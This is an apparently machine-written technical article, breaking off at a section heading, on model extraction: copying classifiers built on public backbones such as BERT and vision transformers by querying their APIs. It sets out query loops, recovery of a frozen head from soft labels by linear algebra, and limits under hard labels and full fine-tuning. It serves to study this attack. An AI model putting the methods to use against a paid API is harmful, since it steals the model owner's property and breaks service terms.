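# Shared public pretrained backbones and cheap model extraction

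## Pretrained backbones, fine-tuning and copying a model through queries

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. The owner of the original model, the *victim*, usually sells access to it through an API. A customer sends an input, pays a small fee and gets a prediction back, without seeing the network itself. An attacker uses the same service but keeps the answers as training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies extraction as an attack that runs from one model to another, whereas poisoning, for example, runs from data to a model.

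Many commercial models are public pretrained networks that a company has trained further on its own data and put behind an API. An attacker can therefore download most of the network before sending any queries. How much protection the API still gives depends on what the further training added.

### Backbones and why companies start from them

A *backbone* is the large pretrained part of a network, which turns an input into a vector of numbers called features. BERT, a language model from Google, is the standard example for text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the word pieces in a large body of text and trained the network to predict them. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence had followed another in the original. The text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and needed no labelling by hand. BERT-base has 110 million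 parameters and summarises an input in 768 numbers; BERT-large has 340 million and uses 1,024. Anyone can load the BERT-base weights with the few lines of code on Hugging Face's *BERT base model (cased)* page.

The usual public backbones for images are ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and vision transformers (ViTs), which cut a picture into patches and process them much as BERT processes words. Both are commonly pretrained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, or on a larger version with 14 million photographs. To reuse such a network for a new task, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, replaced the layer that predicted the ImageNet classes with one for the new classes.

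Starting from a pretrained backbone saves a lot of computing time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues say that pretraining one of their bigger models takes about 30 days on an eight-core cloud machine. Anyone who starts from the pretrained BERT can reproduce each result in Devlin and colleagues' paper in at most an hour on a single cloud processor. A backbone also reduces the need for labelled data, which is scarcer than computing time for most companies. The practice has continued with larger models. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) compares fine-tuning methods for customer support. In that comparison, the small open model Qwen3-0.6B averaged 19.6 on four internal tasks as downloaded and 59.3 after full fine-tuning on each task.

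Public bases are also few compared with the models built on them. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a leading model-sharing site, counted more than 2 million public models, of which the top 200 accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. *The ATOM Report* (2026) lists 152.4 million downloads for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's open family. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps family trees of fine-tuned models and their parents across 1.86 million entries. These counts cover only published models, so they don't show how often private models behind APIs use these bases. Still, an attacker guessing a victim's base can probably start with a short list.

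### The victim as a backbone and a head

On top of the backbone sits a *head*, a small task-specific layer that turns features into class scores. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, write the whole classifier as a composition, and their notation is convenient:

h(x) = f(g(x)), with f(v) = Av + b.

Here g is the backbone, which maps an input x to a vector v of n features, and f is the head. The matrix A has one row for each of the m classes and one column for each feature, and b holds one extra number per class. The result is a list of m raw scores, or logits. Most APIs pass these through the softmax function, which makes them positive and scales them to sum to 1:

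pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of class i.

The head is far smaller than the backbone. A two-class classifier built on BERT-base has 2 × 768 + 2 = 1,538 parameters in its head, compared with 110 million in the backbone. A single linear layer is still a standard head for image classification too, according to *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners* (2025).

*Fine-tuning* means training a pretrained model further on task data. Which parts of the model stay secret depends on how the company fine-tunes it. Let g₀ be the public backbone and g the backbone inside the victim model.

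With a *frozen backbone*, also called linear probing, the company trains only A and b, so g = g₀. The attacker can then compute the victim's features for any input locally, and only the head is unknown. The drawback for the company is lower quality. Devlin and colleagues warn that the vector BERT passes to the head is not a meaningful summary of a sentence without fine-tuning, and Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that their victim models became more accurate the more they let the backbone change.

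*Full fine-tuning* updates every weight. If Φ₀ is the list of all public weights, the company ends up with Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ is as long as Φ₀. But the steps are small. For their main language benchmark, Devlin and colleagues went through the task data three times, at learning rates between 0.00002 and 0.00005. The victim's features now differ from those the attacker can compute, so g₀ only approximates g.

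*LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, lies between these. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + UV, where U is d × r, V is r × k, and r is much smaller than d or k.

Only U and V are trained. For a 768 × 768 matrix and r = 4, they together contain 6,144 numbers, about 1% of the 589,824 in W₀. Their product starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the public model. On RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter successor to BERT, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million parameters and got an average score of 87.2 on eight language tasks, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning.

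LoRA leaves the pretrained weights fixed but changes the features, because the input passes through W₀ + UV. A victim model fine-tuned with LoRA therefore does not have a frozen backbone in the sense used here. The company can also add UV into W₀ before deployment. The model then runs exactly as fast as a fully fine-tuned one, so a customer cannot tell from response times which method the company used.

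### The extraction loop

In *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*, Krishna and Papernot (2020) illustrate the attack with the example of a company that sells a sentiment classifier built on BERT.

1. The attacker collects inputs without labels. *In-distribution* queries resemble the inputs the victim was built for, such as film reviews. Sentences from Wikipedia also serve, and Krishna and Papernot obtained working copies even with random strings of words. The number of inputs the attacker sends is the *query budget*.
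2. The attacker sends each input x to the API.
3. The attacker records the answer. A *soft label* gives a probability for every class, say 0.92 positive and 0.08 negative. A *hard label* gives the top class only: "positive".
4. The attacker downloads a backbone, attaches a head with random weights and fine-tunes the whole on the recorded pairs, as if the victim's answers were the correct ones.

In the last step the copy's probabilities p̂ move towards the victim's probabilities p. The usual training objective is the cross-entropy,

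L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ pₖ(xᵢ) log p̂ₖ(xᵢ),

which sums over the N queries and the m classes. With hard labels, p is 1 for the class the API named and 0 for the others. The procedure is close to distillation, in which an owner trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. But the owner normally has the original training data and full access to the large model, and wants a smaller network. The attacker has neither the data nor the access, and does not need the copy to be small.

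Soft labels give more information per query than hard labels. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both mean "positive", but only 0.51 shows that the input is close to the boundary between the classes. Real APIs may also return something between a hard label and a full set of scores. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists answers that consist of the label alone, the label with its score, the top few scores, all the scores, or the raw logits.

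When an attacker can make many queries, training a copy on the victim's probabilities (soft labels) can be only slightly better than training it on the predicted classes (hard labels). *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) reports an attack on a BERT sentiment classifier using 67,349 queries made from Wikipedia text. The copy reached 91.4% accuracy with soft labels and 91.3% with hard ones, compared with 93.1% for the victim. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the copy reached 77.8% and 77.1% after 392,702 queries. Probabilities help more when the attacker has only a thousand or so queries, and the method that recovers a head exactly by algebra uses them directly.

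### Accuracy and agreement

There are two ways to score a copy. *Accuracy* is the share of test inputs the copy labels correctly. *Agreement*, which much of the literature calls fidelity, is the share on which the copy and the victim give the same label, right or wrong. The table below shows invented results for a victim and two copies on ten film reviews.

| Review | Correct label | Victim | Copy A | Copy B |
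|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| 2 | positive | negative | positive | negative |
| 3 | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| 4 | positive | positive | negative | positive |
| 5 | positive | positive | positive | negative |
| 6 | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| 7 | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| 8 | negative | negative | negative | negative |
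| 9 | negative | negative | positive | negative |
| 10 | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Agreement with victim | | | 60% | 90% |

Copy A has the same accuracy as the victim but makes its mistakes on different reviews, so it disagrees with the victim on four out of ten. Copy B is less accurate but imitates the victim much more closely, because it repeats both of the victim's mistakes. Which copy is better depends on the attacker's purpose. Accuracy matters more to an attacker who wants to stop paying for the API or sell a rival service. An attacker who plans to search the copy for inputs that fool the victim cares more about agreement, since a weakness of the copy is useful only if the victim shares it.

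Two accurate models agree on most inputs because both are usually right, so it is easy to read too much into agreement figures. If the victim is wrong on 7% of inputs and the copy on 9%, they can disagree on at most 16%. In the sentiment experiment with soft labels, the two agreed on 94.9% of the test sentences, compared with about 86% if their mistakes had been independent. The copy therefore shared many of the victim's mistakes, though some of the overlap must come from sentences that are hard for any classifier.

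A copy made by training can fall short of 100% agreement with the original model even when the sources of randomness are matched. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with copies of a classifier for small pictures of clothing. Agreement on test images was 93.7% when the copy had the same random starting weights and order of training examples as the original, and 93.4% when both were different. On pure noise, these figures fell to 65.7% and 60.2%, so an agreement score applies only to the kind of input used to measure it.

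### What the attacker knows about the backbone

In that experiment, training the victim and the copy from the same random weights (*shared initialisation*) made almost no difference on ordinary test images. But when the shared weights are BERT's, the attacker starts with everything the backbone learned in pretraining, including the features from which the victim's training began.

An attacker may have the victim's exact backbone (the same weights, not just the same design), a different pretrained backbone, or no pretrained backbone, in which case the attacker trains a network from random weights. In the second case, the attacker might use XLNet, another public language model, where the victim uses BERT. Krishna and colleagues ran all three kinds of attack. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. They call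 the setting black-box when the attacker knows almost nothing about the model's construction and grey-box when the attacker knows part of it. An attacker with the exact backbone is in the grey-box setting.

The middle case matters because comparing the exact backbone with no backbone mixes two benefits. Any good backbone already separates positive reviews from negative ones fairly well, so even a few labels help a lot. The victim's own backbone also gives the attacker the same coordinates. The 768 columns of A correspond to that backbone's 768 features, and a different backbone has other features, even if it also has 768 of them. An attacker without the victim's backbone cannot solve for A and has to train a new head for the new features.

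Published results often don't separate the benefit of good pretrained features from the benefit of sharing those features with the victim. In *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (2025), pretrained ResNet weights raised the copy's accuracy and its agreement with the victim, especially with small query sets, but comparing pretrained with untrained weights doesn't show how much each benefit contributed. A low query count doesn't prove that a pretrained backbone helped, either. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of house-number photographs with 250 queries and reached 95.8% accuracy, against the victim's 97.4%. Their attacker had no pretrained backbone, but it had the victim's training images without the labels and trained on those as well.

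If the victim company trained only a head on a frozen public backbone, its remaining secrets are the head, which has 1,538 numbers in the BERT example, and whatever an attacker can infer from them about the company's data. With LoRA, the thin matrices are also secret. Full fine-tuning changes all 110 million weights, but an attacker only needs to reproduce the combined effect of those changes on the inputs that customers actually send, not recover the change to each weight.

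## Frozen backbones: recovering the classification head by linear algebra

When a company trains only a head on a frozen public backbone, an attacker who receives soft labels can calculate the head instead of training an imitation of it. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues worked out the method for text classifiers. The attacker runs each query through the downloaded backbone and the API, and so knows the vector that went into the victim's head and the probabilities that came out. Each pair gives linear equations in the head's weights, and enough pairs determine them.

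Researchers used linear algebra to recover classifiers before BERT existed. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) recovered two-class logistic regression models, which are linear classifiers, with one more query than the number of input features, or 41 queries on average for the models they tested. Their attacker could send any feature vector directly to the linear model, whereas a customer of a BERT classifier sends a sentence and can't freely choose the 768 features that result.

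Earlier algebraic attacks on neural networks required the attacker to choose the feature vectors. They changed one feature at a time and read a column of A off the change in the scores. To do the same to a BERT classifier, an attacker would have to find a sentence that produces each chosen vector, which amounts to inverting BERT. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues noticed that the attacker only needs to know the vectors.

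### Solving for the head from raw scores

Suppose first that the API returns raw scores. The head computes z = Av + b from the feature vector v, so the score of class i is

zᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ + bᵢ.

The attacker gets zᵢ from the API and v₁ to vₙ from the public backbone. The n weights and bᵢ remain unknown, and n + 1 queries give the n + 1 equations needed to solve for them. The same queries also determine the weights and biases of the other classes, because each response contains a score for every class. The number of queries therefore depends on the number of features, not the number of classes.

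In matrix form, the attacker puts a 1 on top of each feature vector and sets the N columns side by side in a matrix Y with n + 1 rows. The scores form a matrix Z with one row per class. Then

(b A) Y = Z, and if N = n + 1, (b A) = Z Y⁻¹.

The inverse exists as long as no column of Y is a linear combination of the others, which means that every query adds new information. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1 if the feature vectors are uniformly random points in a cube. Roughly, the vectors collected so far span a flat slice of the space, and a new random point has zero probability of landing exactly on it. BERT's features are not uniformly random, so experiments are needed to find out whether this works on a real backbone.

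### Removing the softmax constant

If the API returns softmax probabilities instead, the attacker takes their logarithms:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The last term causes the trouble. It depends on all the weights at once, in a non-linear way, and it changes from query to query. Within a single answer, however, it is the same for every class. The attacker can therefore subtract the log-probability of class 1 from each of the others:

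log pᵢ − log p₁ = zᵢ − z₁ = (aᵢ − a₁)·v + (bᵢ − b₁),

where aᵢ is the row of A for class i. This is linear again, with the differences aᵢ − a₁ and bᵢ − b₁ as the unknowns. The attacker solves for them as before and fills in zeros for class 1.

Every row of the recovered head differs from the victim's by a₁. The two heads still give the same probabilities for every input, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax output. No attack can do better from probabilities alone, because heads that differ only in this way return identical answers to every query. A head with m classes has m(n + 1) weights, but its probabilities depend only on (m − 1)(n + 1) differences between them, and each soft label supplies m − 1 equations. The two-class head on BERT-base has 1,538 weights but only 769 differences, which 769 queries are enough to find.

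Tramèr and colleagues treated classifiers with more than two classes as a non-linear system and solved it by numerical optimisation, using about one query per unknown weight. They used 650 queries for a ten-class model of handwritten digits with 64 features. With the subtraction, 65 queries would be enough in principle.

### A worked example

Take a two-class head on a backbone with only two features. Let w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5 be the differences between the "positive" and "negative" rows. If p is the probability of "positive", then

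log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + b.

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. The attacker sends three inputs that the public backbone maps to the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

| Features | Right-hand side | Probability from the API | Log-odds | Probability to one decimal | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | w₁ + b | 0.924 | 2.498 | 0.9 | 2.197 |
| (0, 1) | w₂ + b | 0.378 | −0.498 | 0.4 | −0.405 |
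| (1, 1) | w₁ + w₂ + b | 0.818 | 1.503 | 0.8 | 1.386 |

With values rounded to three decimals, subtracting the second equation from the third gives w₁ = 2.001. Subtracting the first from the third gives w₂ = −0.995, and the first equation then gives b = 0.497. The small errors come from this rounding.

If the probabilities are rounded to one decimal, the same steps give w = (1.79, −0.81) and b = 0.41. The copy's probabilities are noticeably wrong, but most of its labels are right. The victim labels an input "positive" when v₂ is less than 2v₁ + 0.5, and the copy does so when v₂ is less than about 2.21v₁ + 0.5. Their labels differ only for inputs between those two lines, such as (1, 2.6).

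Rounding damages confident answers most. At one decimal, any probability of 0.95 or more becomes 1.0, which has infinite log-odds, so the attacker can't use that answer as an equation. Keeping more digits removes most of the problem. On small softmax models, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to their attack.

### Why attackers send more than n + 1 queries

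The three inputs in the example differed enough to keep errors small. Suppose the third had features (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 1). Its log-odds are 2.4, and the attacker gets w₂ by subtracting the first equation from the third and dividing by 0.1, which multiplies any error in the difference by ten. If the probabilities are rounded to three decimals, the estimate of w₂ is −0.957 instead of −1. If they are rounded to one decimal, both become 0.9 and the estimate is 0.

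Real feature vectors are often alike in many directions, and computers store them with limited precision, so Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues recommend collecting more than n + 1 answers. No head then fits all the equations exactly, so the attacker takes the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, and the rounding errors partly cancel. Khilar's *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) measures the effect of noise on a closely related attack, using a simulated model with 64 features. The typical error in the recovered weights grew roughly in proportion to the noise in the scores, from 0.0003 at a noise level of 0.01 to 0.036 at 1.

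Some backbones produce features that don't span the whole feature space. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that the feature vectors of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, have 768 entries but effectively occupy only 757 dimensions. Extra queries would not help to determine the weights of a head on such a backbone in the 11 missing directions. This hardly affects the copy, though, because those weights never change an answer if no input produces features in those directions.

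### What the attacker gains from knowing the features

Carlini and colleagues also carried out an attack much like this one on models whose backbones they did not have. For under $20 they recovered the last layer of two OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, but only up to an unknown square matrix G. The reason is that, for any invertible G,

W v = (W G)(G⁻¹ v).

For any invertible matrix G, a last layer W with features v produces the same scores as a last layer WG with features G⁻¹v, so an attacker can't tell the two apart from the scores alone. If the attacker can also compute v, only one W fits. Knowing the features also makes the stolen layer usable. The attackers of ada and babbage recovered a last layer but had no features to use as its input, whereas someone who attaches a recovered head to the public BERT has a working classifier.

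Their method also relies on a language model having far more possible outputs than features. A classifier with two or three classes and 768 features has far fewer outputs than features, so an attacker could not even determine the number of features from its scores alone. For an ordinary classifier, this kind of algebra therefore works only with the victim's own features or a linear transformation of them.

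Gradient descent can also recover the classification head on a frozen backbone. In *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, Phuong and Lampert (2019) studied a linear two-class model trained by gradient descent on the soft labels of another linear model. They proved that it converges to the other model's weights when there are at least as many examples as features. With fewer examples, it converges to the projection of those weights onto the span of the examples. The theorem assumes very small training steps and training until convergence. Under those conditions, an attacker who follows the ordinary extraction loop but trains only the head gets the same head as one who solves the equations. Solving the equations avoids having to choose a learning rate or stopping point.

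### Results on frozen BERT models

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In MNLI, it classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built victim models on BERT-base and on BERT-small, which has four layers and 512 features, and used sentences from each task's test set as queries. The core of the attack took 20 lines of code.

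| Task | Backbone | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT-base | 769 | 75% | 100% |
| SST-2 | BERT-small | 513 | 70% | 100% |
| MNLI | BERT-base | 1,536 | 43% | 100% |
| MNLI | BERT-small | 1,024 | 45% | 100% |

On SST-2, the attack succeeded with exactly n + 1 queries, so BERT's features are varied enough in practice even though they are not uniformly random. On MNLI, it took twice as many queries as there are features. (The paper's text gives 1,536 for BERT-base, but its results table swaps the two MNLI counts.) A third class does not require more queries in theory, so the extra ones probably made up for limited numerical precision.

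These copies agreed completely with the victim models, both on the task's validation sentences and on random strings of words. There were fewer than 1,600 queries, all ordinary sentences of the kind a paying customer might send.

The victim models, however, would have made poor products. Guessing gets 50% on SST-2 and 33% on MNLI, and BERT-base with a frozen backbone beat chance by only ten points on MNLI, the harder task. When the backbone was trained too, the same model reached 91% on SST-2 and 83% on MNLI. The frozen models may have done badly partly because their heads were trained for three passes at a learning rate of 0.00002, which is normal for fine-tuning all of BERT but very low for a new linear layer. In any case, a company that wanted to sell a text classifier in 2021 had a strong reason to fine-tune the backbone, and the equations then hold only approximately.

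### Frozen backbones that make good classifiers

For image models, however, *Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj, Varma and Arora, 2025) describes training only the last layer as increasingly popular, because it takes little compute and works well. The paper's own victim models, built on a frozen ViT-L/16 (a vision transformer with 303 million parameters), reached 97.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), 94.1% on Caltech-256 (objects in 256 classes) and 87.4% on Indoor-67 (photographs of 67 types of indoor scene).

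Newer backbones are even better. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters, trained on unlabeled images. A linear head on the frozen network classifies 88.4% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 89.3% for a rival backbone, PEcore. On iNaturalist 2021, a difficult collection of plant and animal species, the frozen DINOv3 gets 89.8%. A business could sell classifiers this good, and the attack works on them unchanged if they return precise probabilities.

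Performance still depends on the task. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained linear heads on 15 frozen image backbones and 18 datasets. A DINOv3 with 307 million parameters scored 98.8% on CIFAR-10 and 93.8% on Food-101 (101 kinds of dish), but 61.0% on Quickdraw (sketches from a game) and 5.1% on RxRx1 (microscope images). Nine frozen language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families averaged between 55.5% and 61.5% on 24 multilingual text classification tasks. Companies that classify unusual images or text therefore still have something to gain from changing the backbone.

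The attacker must also know which of the backbone's internal vectors goes into the head. Most people use the output of the last layer, but Odonnat and colleagues found that other places often work better, by up to ten percentage points for images. They compared eight places in every layer, which makes 192 candidates in a 24-layer network such as ViT-L/16. A company that picks an unusual one makes the attack more laborious, but probably doesn't stop it. In what Tramèr and colleagues call extract-and-test, the attacker collects the victim's answers once and tests each guess about the model against them offline. With a frozen backbone, the wrong vectors would leave large errors in the equations and the right ones almost none. The attacker needs more than n + 1 answers for this, because with exactly n + 1 almost any set of vectors fits perfectly.

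A non-linear head is harder to recover. For object detection, *DINOv3* puts a trained component with 100 million parameters on top of the frozen backbone. An attacker can still compute the inputs to such a component, but can't solve for its weights with linear equations and would have to train a replacement.

### What changes with hard labels

A hard label gives the attacker inequalities instead of equations. If the victim model returns "class i", the attacker learns only that zᵢ was at least as large as every other score. In the worked example, the three labels are "positive", "negative" and "positive", so w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0. The true head satisfies these conditions, but so does w = (5, −1) with b = 0.5, which classifies the input (1, 3) differently. The labels also don't reveal the overall scale of w and b, since doubling both changes the probabilities without changing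 any label.

The gap between soft and hard labels grows with the size of the head. A 67-class head on the 1,024 features of ViT-L/16 has 67 × 1,025 = 68,675 weights, including biases. Softmax outputs depend only on the differences between classes, so the attacker has 66 × 1,025 = 67,650 unknowns to recover. Each soft label supplies 66 equations, so 1,025 queries would in principle determine them all. A hard label names one of 67 classes and therefore carries at most 6.1 bits of information. Even 5,000 hard labels contain no more than about 30,000 bits, or less than half a bit per unknown.

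Raj and colleagues ran the hard-label attack on a head of exactly this size in their Indoor-67 victim. Their attacker used the same backbone as the victim, ViT-L/16, and sent 5,000 random ImageNet photographs, almost five times as many queries as the algebra requires. It set aside 10% of the answers for tuning and trained only a head on the rest. The copy still agreed with the victim on only 60.5% of the test pictures, or 58.5% according to the paper's supplement. It labelled 59.0% correctly, compared with 87.4% for the victim.

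Hard labels are probably not the only reason. Most ImageNet photographs show objects and animals, not rooms, and the room type a victim assigns to a picture of a dog is of little use for telling a kitchen from a pantry. The results of the same attack on the other two victims are consistent with this explanation. Agreement was 94.3% on CIFAR-10, where 5,000 queries come to 500 per class if the answers are spread evenly. On Caltech-256 it was 62.9%, slightly higher than on Indoor-67 even though there were only about 20 queries per class. Caltech's object categories are closer to the content of ImageNet photographs, which may have made up for the larger number of classes.

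Unsuitable photographs would matter much less to an attacker with soft labels. The equations hold for any input, even a photograph of a dog sent to a classifier of rooms, provided that the features vary enough and the API returns enough digits. Raj and colleagues did not try soft labels on these victims, so we can't tell from their results how much of the shortfall came from the labels and how much from the photographs.

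An attacker who receives only hard labels can make up for some of the missing information by sending more queries and choosing them well. For small softmax models with at most 105 features, Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly chose new queries near the copy's current boundary between classes. They reached more than 99.9% agreement with 100 queries per weight, about 100 times as many as their equation-solving attack needed. At that rate, extracting the 67-class head would take nearly 7 million queries. This estimate extrapolates from much smaller models and assumes that the attacker can find photographs whose features lie close to the boundary, which is harder than setting the feature values directly. An attacker who accepts 90% agreement would need far fewer queries.

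## Fully fine-tuned backbones: how much is left to learn

When a company fine-tunes the whole network, the attacker no longer knows the features that enter the victim's head. If the public weights are θ₀ and the weights behind the API are θ₀ + Δ, then for BERT-base Δ contains about 110 million numbers, whereas 769 numbers determine a two-class head on a frozen backbone. Yet copies of some fine-tuned BERT classifiers agree with the victim on more than 90% of inputs after fewer than 2,000 queries, so the length of Δ must be a poor predictor of how many queries extraction takes.

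One possible reason is that Δ is small. Another is that its useful part is simple enough to describe with a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Good evidence supports both, but neither guarantees a cheap copy.

### How far the weights move

*Revealing Secrets From Pre-trained Models* (Al Rafi, Feng and Jeon, 2022) compared large fine-tuned BERT-type models from Hugging Face, Meta and NVIDIA with the public models they came from. It measured how much each weight had changed in one 1,024 × 1,024 matrix from each of the 24 layers. The changes were below 0.002 for the Hugging Face and Meta models. They averaged about 0.025 for NVIDIA's model, but shrank to the level of the other two when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with NVIDIA's own script. By contrast, fine-tuned models from different vendors differed from each other by 0.075 to 0.1 on average.

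*Decepticon* (Al Rafi, Feng and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 70 pretrained and 170 fine-tuned models. In the plotted examples, almost half of the weights were within 0.002 of their values in the model's own base, while fewer than 3% were that close to a different base.

How far fine-tuning moves the weights also depends on the task. In *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020), Radiya-Dixit and Wang fine-tuned BERT-base on eight language tasks and measured how far its attention-layer weights moved. The distance ranged from 0.1 to 3.3, compared with about 20 between two random initialisations. MNLI, a sentence-pair task, moved the weights furthest. The angle between old and new weights grew roughly with the square root of the number of training steps. MNLI took 36,816 steps and the film-review task SST-2 took 6,315, so by this rule MNLI should move the weights about 2.4 times as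 far. Model size also seems to matter. In *SPDF* (2023), the weights of the larger of two GPT-style models moved less.

These small distances don't mean that an attacker who has the public weights nearly has the victim model. The public model is just as close to the victim, and it can't do the task. In the *Decepticon* experiments, nine BERT-base models fine-tuned for nine different tasks differed from one another by less than 0.002 per weight on average, except in the last layer. Tiny changes can add up to a large effect if they all push in the same direction. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of 768 inputs of size 1. If every weight changes by 0.002 in the direction that raises the sum, the feature rises by about 1.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting the feature by about 0.06.

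The small weight changes made by fine-tuning can have a large effect on accuracy. Al Rafi and colleagues took a 12-layer BERT-base model fine-tuned for question answering and restored the public weights in its first layers. With two layers restored, accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 79.1%, but it fell to 71.9% with four and 64.6% with six. Part of the loss may come from a mismatch, because the later layers had adapted to the changed early ones. Still, an attacker who assumed that half of the victim's layers were unchanged would lose about 15 points of accuracy despite being nearly right about every weight.

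### Treating the change as linear

If Δ is small enough, the mathematics of the frozen case partly comes back. Let h(x; θ) be the list of raw class scores that a network with weights θ gives for input x. A first-order approximation says

h(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ h(x; θ₀) + J(x)Δ.

J(x) is the *Jacobian*, a matrix with one row for each class and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that class's score changes with that weight, measured at θ₀. The attacker can compute J(x) from the public model for any input, so the equation is linear in the unknown Δ.

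A network with two weights shows when this approximation works. Let h(x) = uwx, with public weights u = w = 1, so that J(x) = (x, x). If fine-tuning raises both weights to 1.1, the true score rises by 0.21x and the approximation gives 0.2x. If it raises both to 2, the score rises by 3x and the approximation gives 2x. The error is x times the product of the two weight changes, so it is negligible while both are small but grows quickly as they increase. A deep network multiplies the effects of many layers, so its error contains many such products.

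Suppose the approximation holds and the attacker has N answers from a two-class victim. Each answer gives one equation for the log-odds, so 1,536 queries give 1,536 equations in 110 million unknowns. Infinitely many versions of Δ fit. Gradient descent from θ₀ on the squared error picks the shortest one, just as it does for a linear head with too few examples. If J now holds the N rows of derivatives of the log-odds and r holds the differences between the victim's log-odds and the public model's, that solution is

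Δ̂ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ r.

The copy's error on a new input then comes only from the part of that input's Jacobian row that no combination of the query rows can reproduce. So the attacker only needs to learn Δ's effect on the kinds of input that matter, rather than all of Δ. Queries that resemble those inputs help a lot, but even a large number of queries with quite different Jacobians may not help at all.

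The N × N matrix JJᵀ, called the *neural tangent kernel*, compares every query with every other. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked whether it describes the fine-tuning of real language models. They required the linear approximation to hold and the Jacobian to stay about the same throughout training. Under these conditions, ordinary gradient descent moves the weights only along the Jacobian rows of the training examples. For a two-class model trained on 32 examples, Δ then has at most 32 degrees of freedom, even though training changes millions of weights.

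The experiments tested RoBERTa-base on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. Eight of the tasks consistently met the paper's conditions, though the thresholds were lenient, since the linear model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. On SST-2, one of the eight, the kernel method reached 88.3% accuracy with 32 labelled sentences, and fine-tuning reached 89.0%. On MNLI, which consistently failed the conditions, the kernel method reached 60.4% with 192 labelled sentence pairs, and fine-tuning reached 68.7%.

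These results depended on a prompt. Malladi and colleagues turned each task into filling in a blank, such as "It was [great/terrible]" after a film review, and used the public model's scores for the two words instead of adding a new head. On tasks where the gap between the kernel method and fine-tuning had been 3 points, it grew to as much as 16 without a prompt. They argue that a good prompt makes the task a special case of pretraining, so the model needs only a small adjustment. They suspect the prompt is the problem on MNLI, because it inserts "Maybe" between two sentences and often produces bad grammar.

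A new head also makes extraction harder. Δ affects the scores through the head, so J(x) depends on the head's weights A. Those weights start out public in a prompted model, but in the usual classifier they start from random numbers that only the company knows. The classifier's equations therefore contain products of two unknowns, A and Δ, and are no longer linear even if Δ is tiny.

Other measurements suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the linear region. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) fine-tuned vision transformers from CLIP, a public model pretrained on images and text, for eight image tasks. They then put each resulting Δ into the linear approximation. On single tasks, the approximation did clearly worse than the real network at every model size, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. The same happened when they added the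 weight changes from all eight tasks to one model. The smallest network then averaged 71.4% accuracy and its linear version 57.1%, while the largest averaged 85.1% and its linear version 75.2%.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to keep training in the linear region by penalising distance from θ₀. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA on SST-2, a moderate penalty cut the distance from 2.52 to 0.34 and lowered accuracy only from 91.6% to 91.2%. So a good solution exists much closer to the public weights than the one ordinary training reaches. But the divergence between the model's predictions and those of its linear version fell only from 0.54 to 0.43. A much stronger penalty reduced it to 0.32 but lowered accuracy by about two points. The linear approximation is therefore useful for understanding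 why a shared backbone helps, but an attacker can't rely on it to solve for Δ.

### How many numbers a task needs

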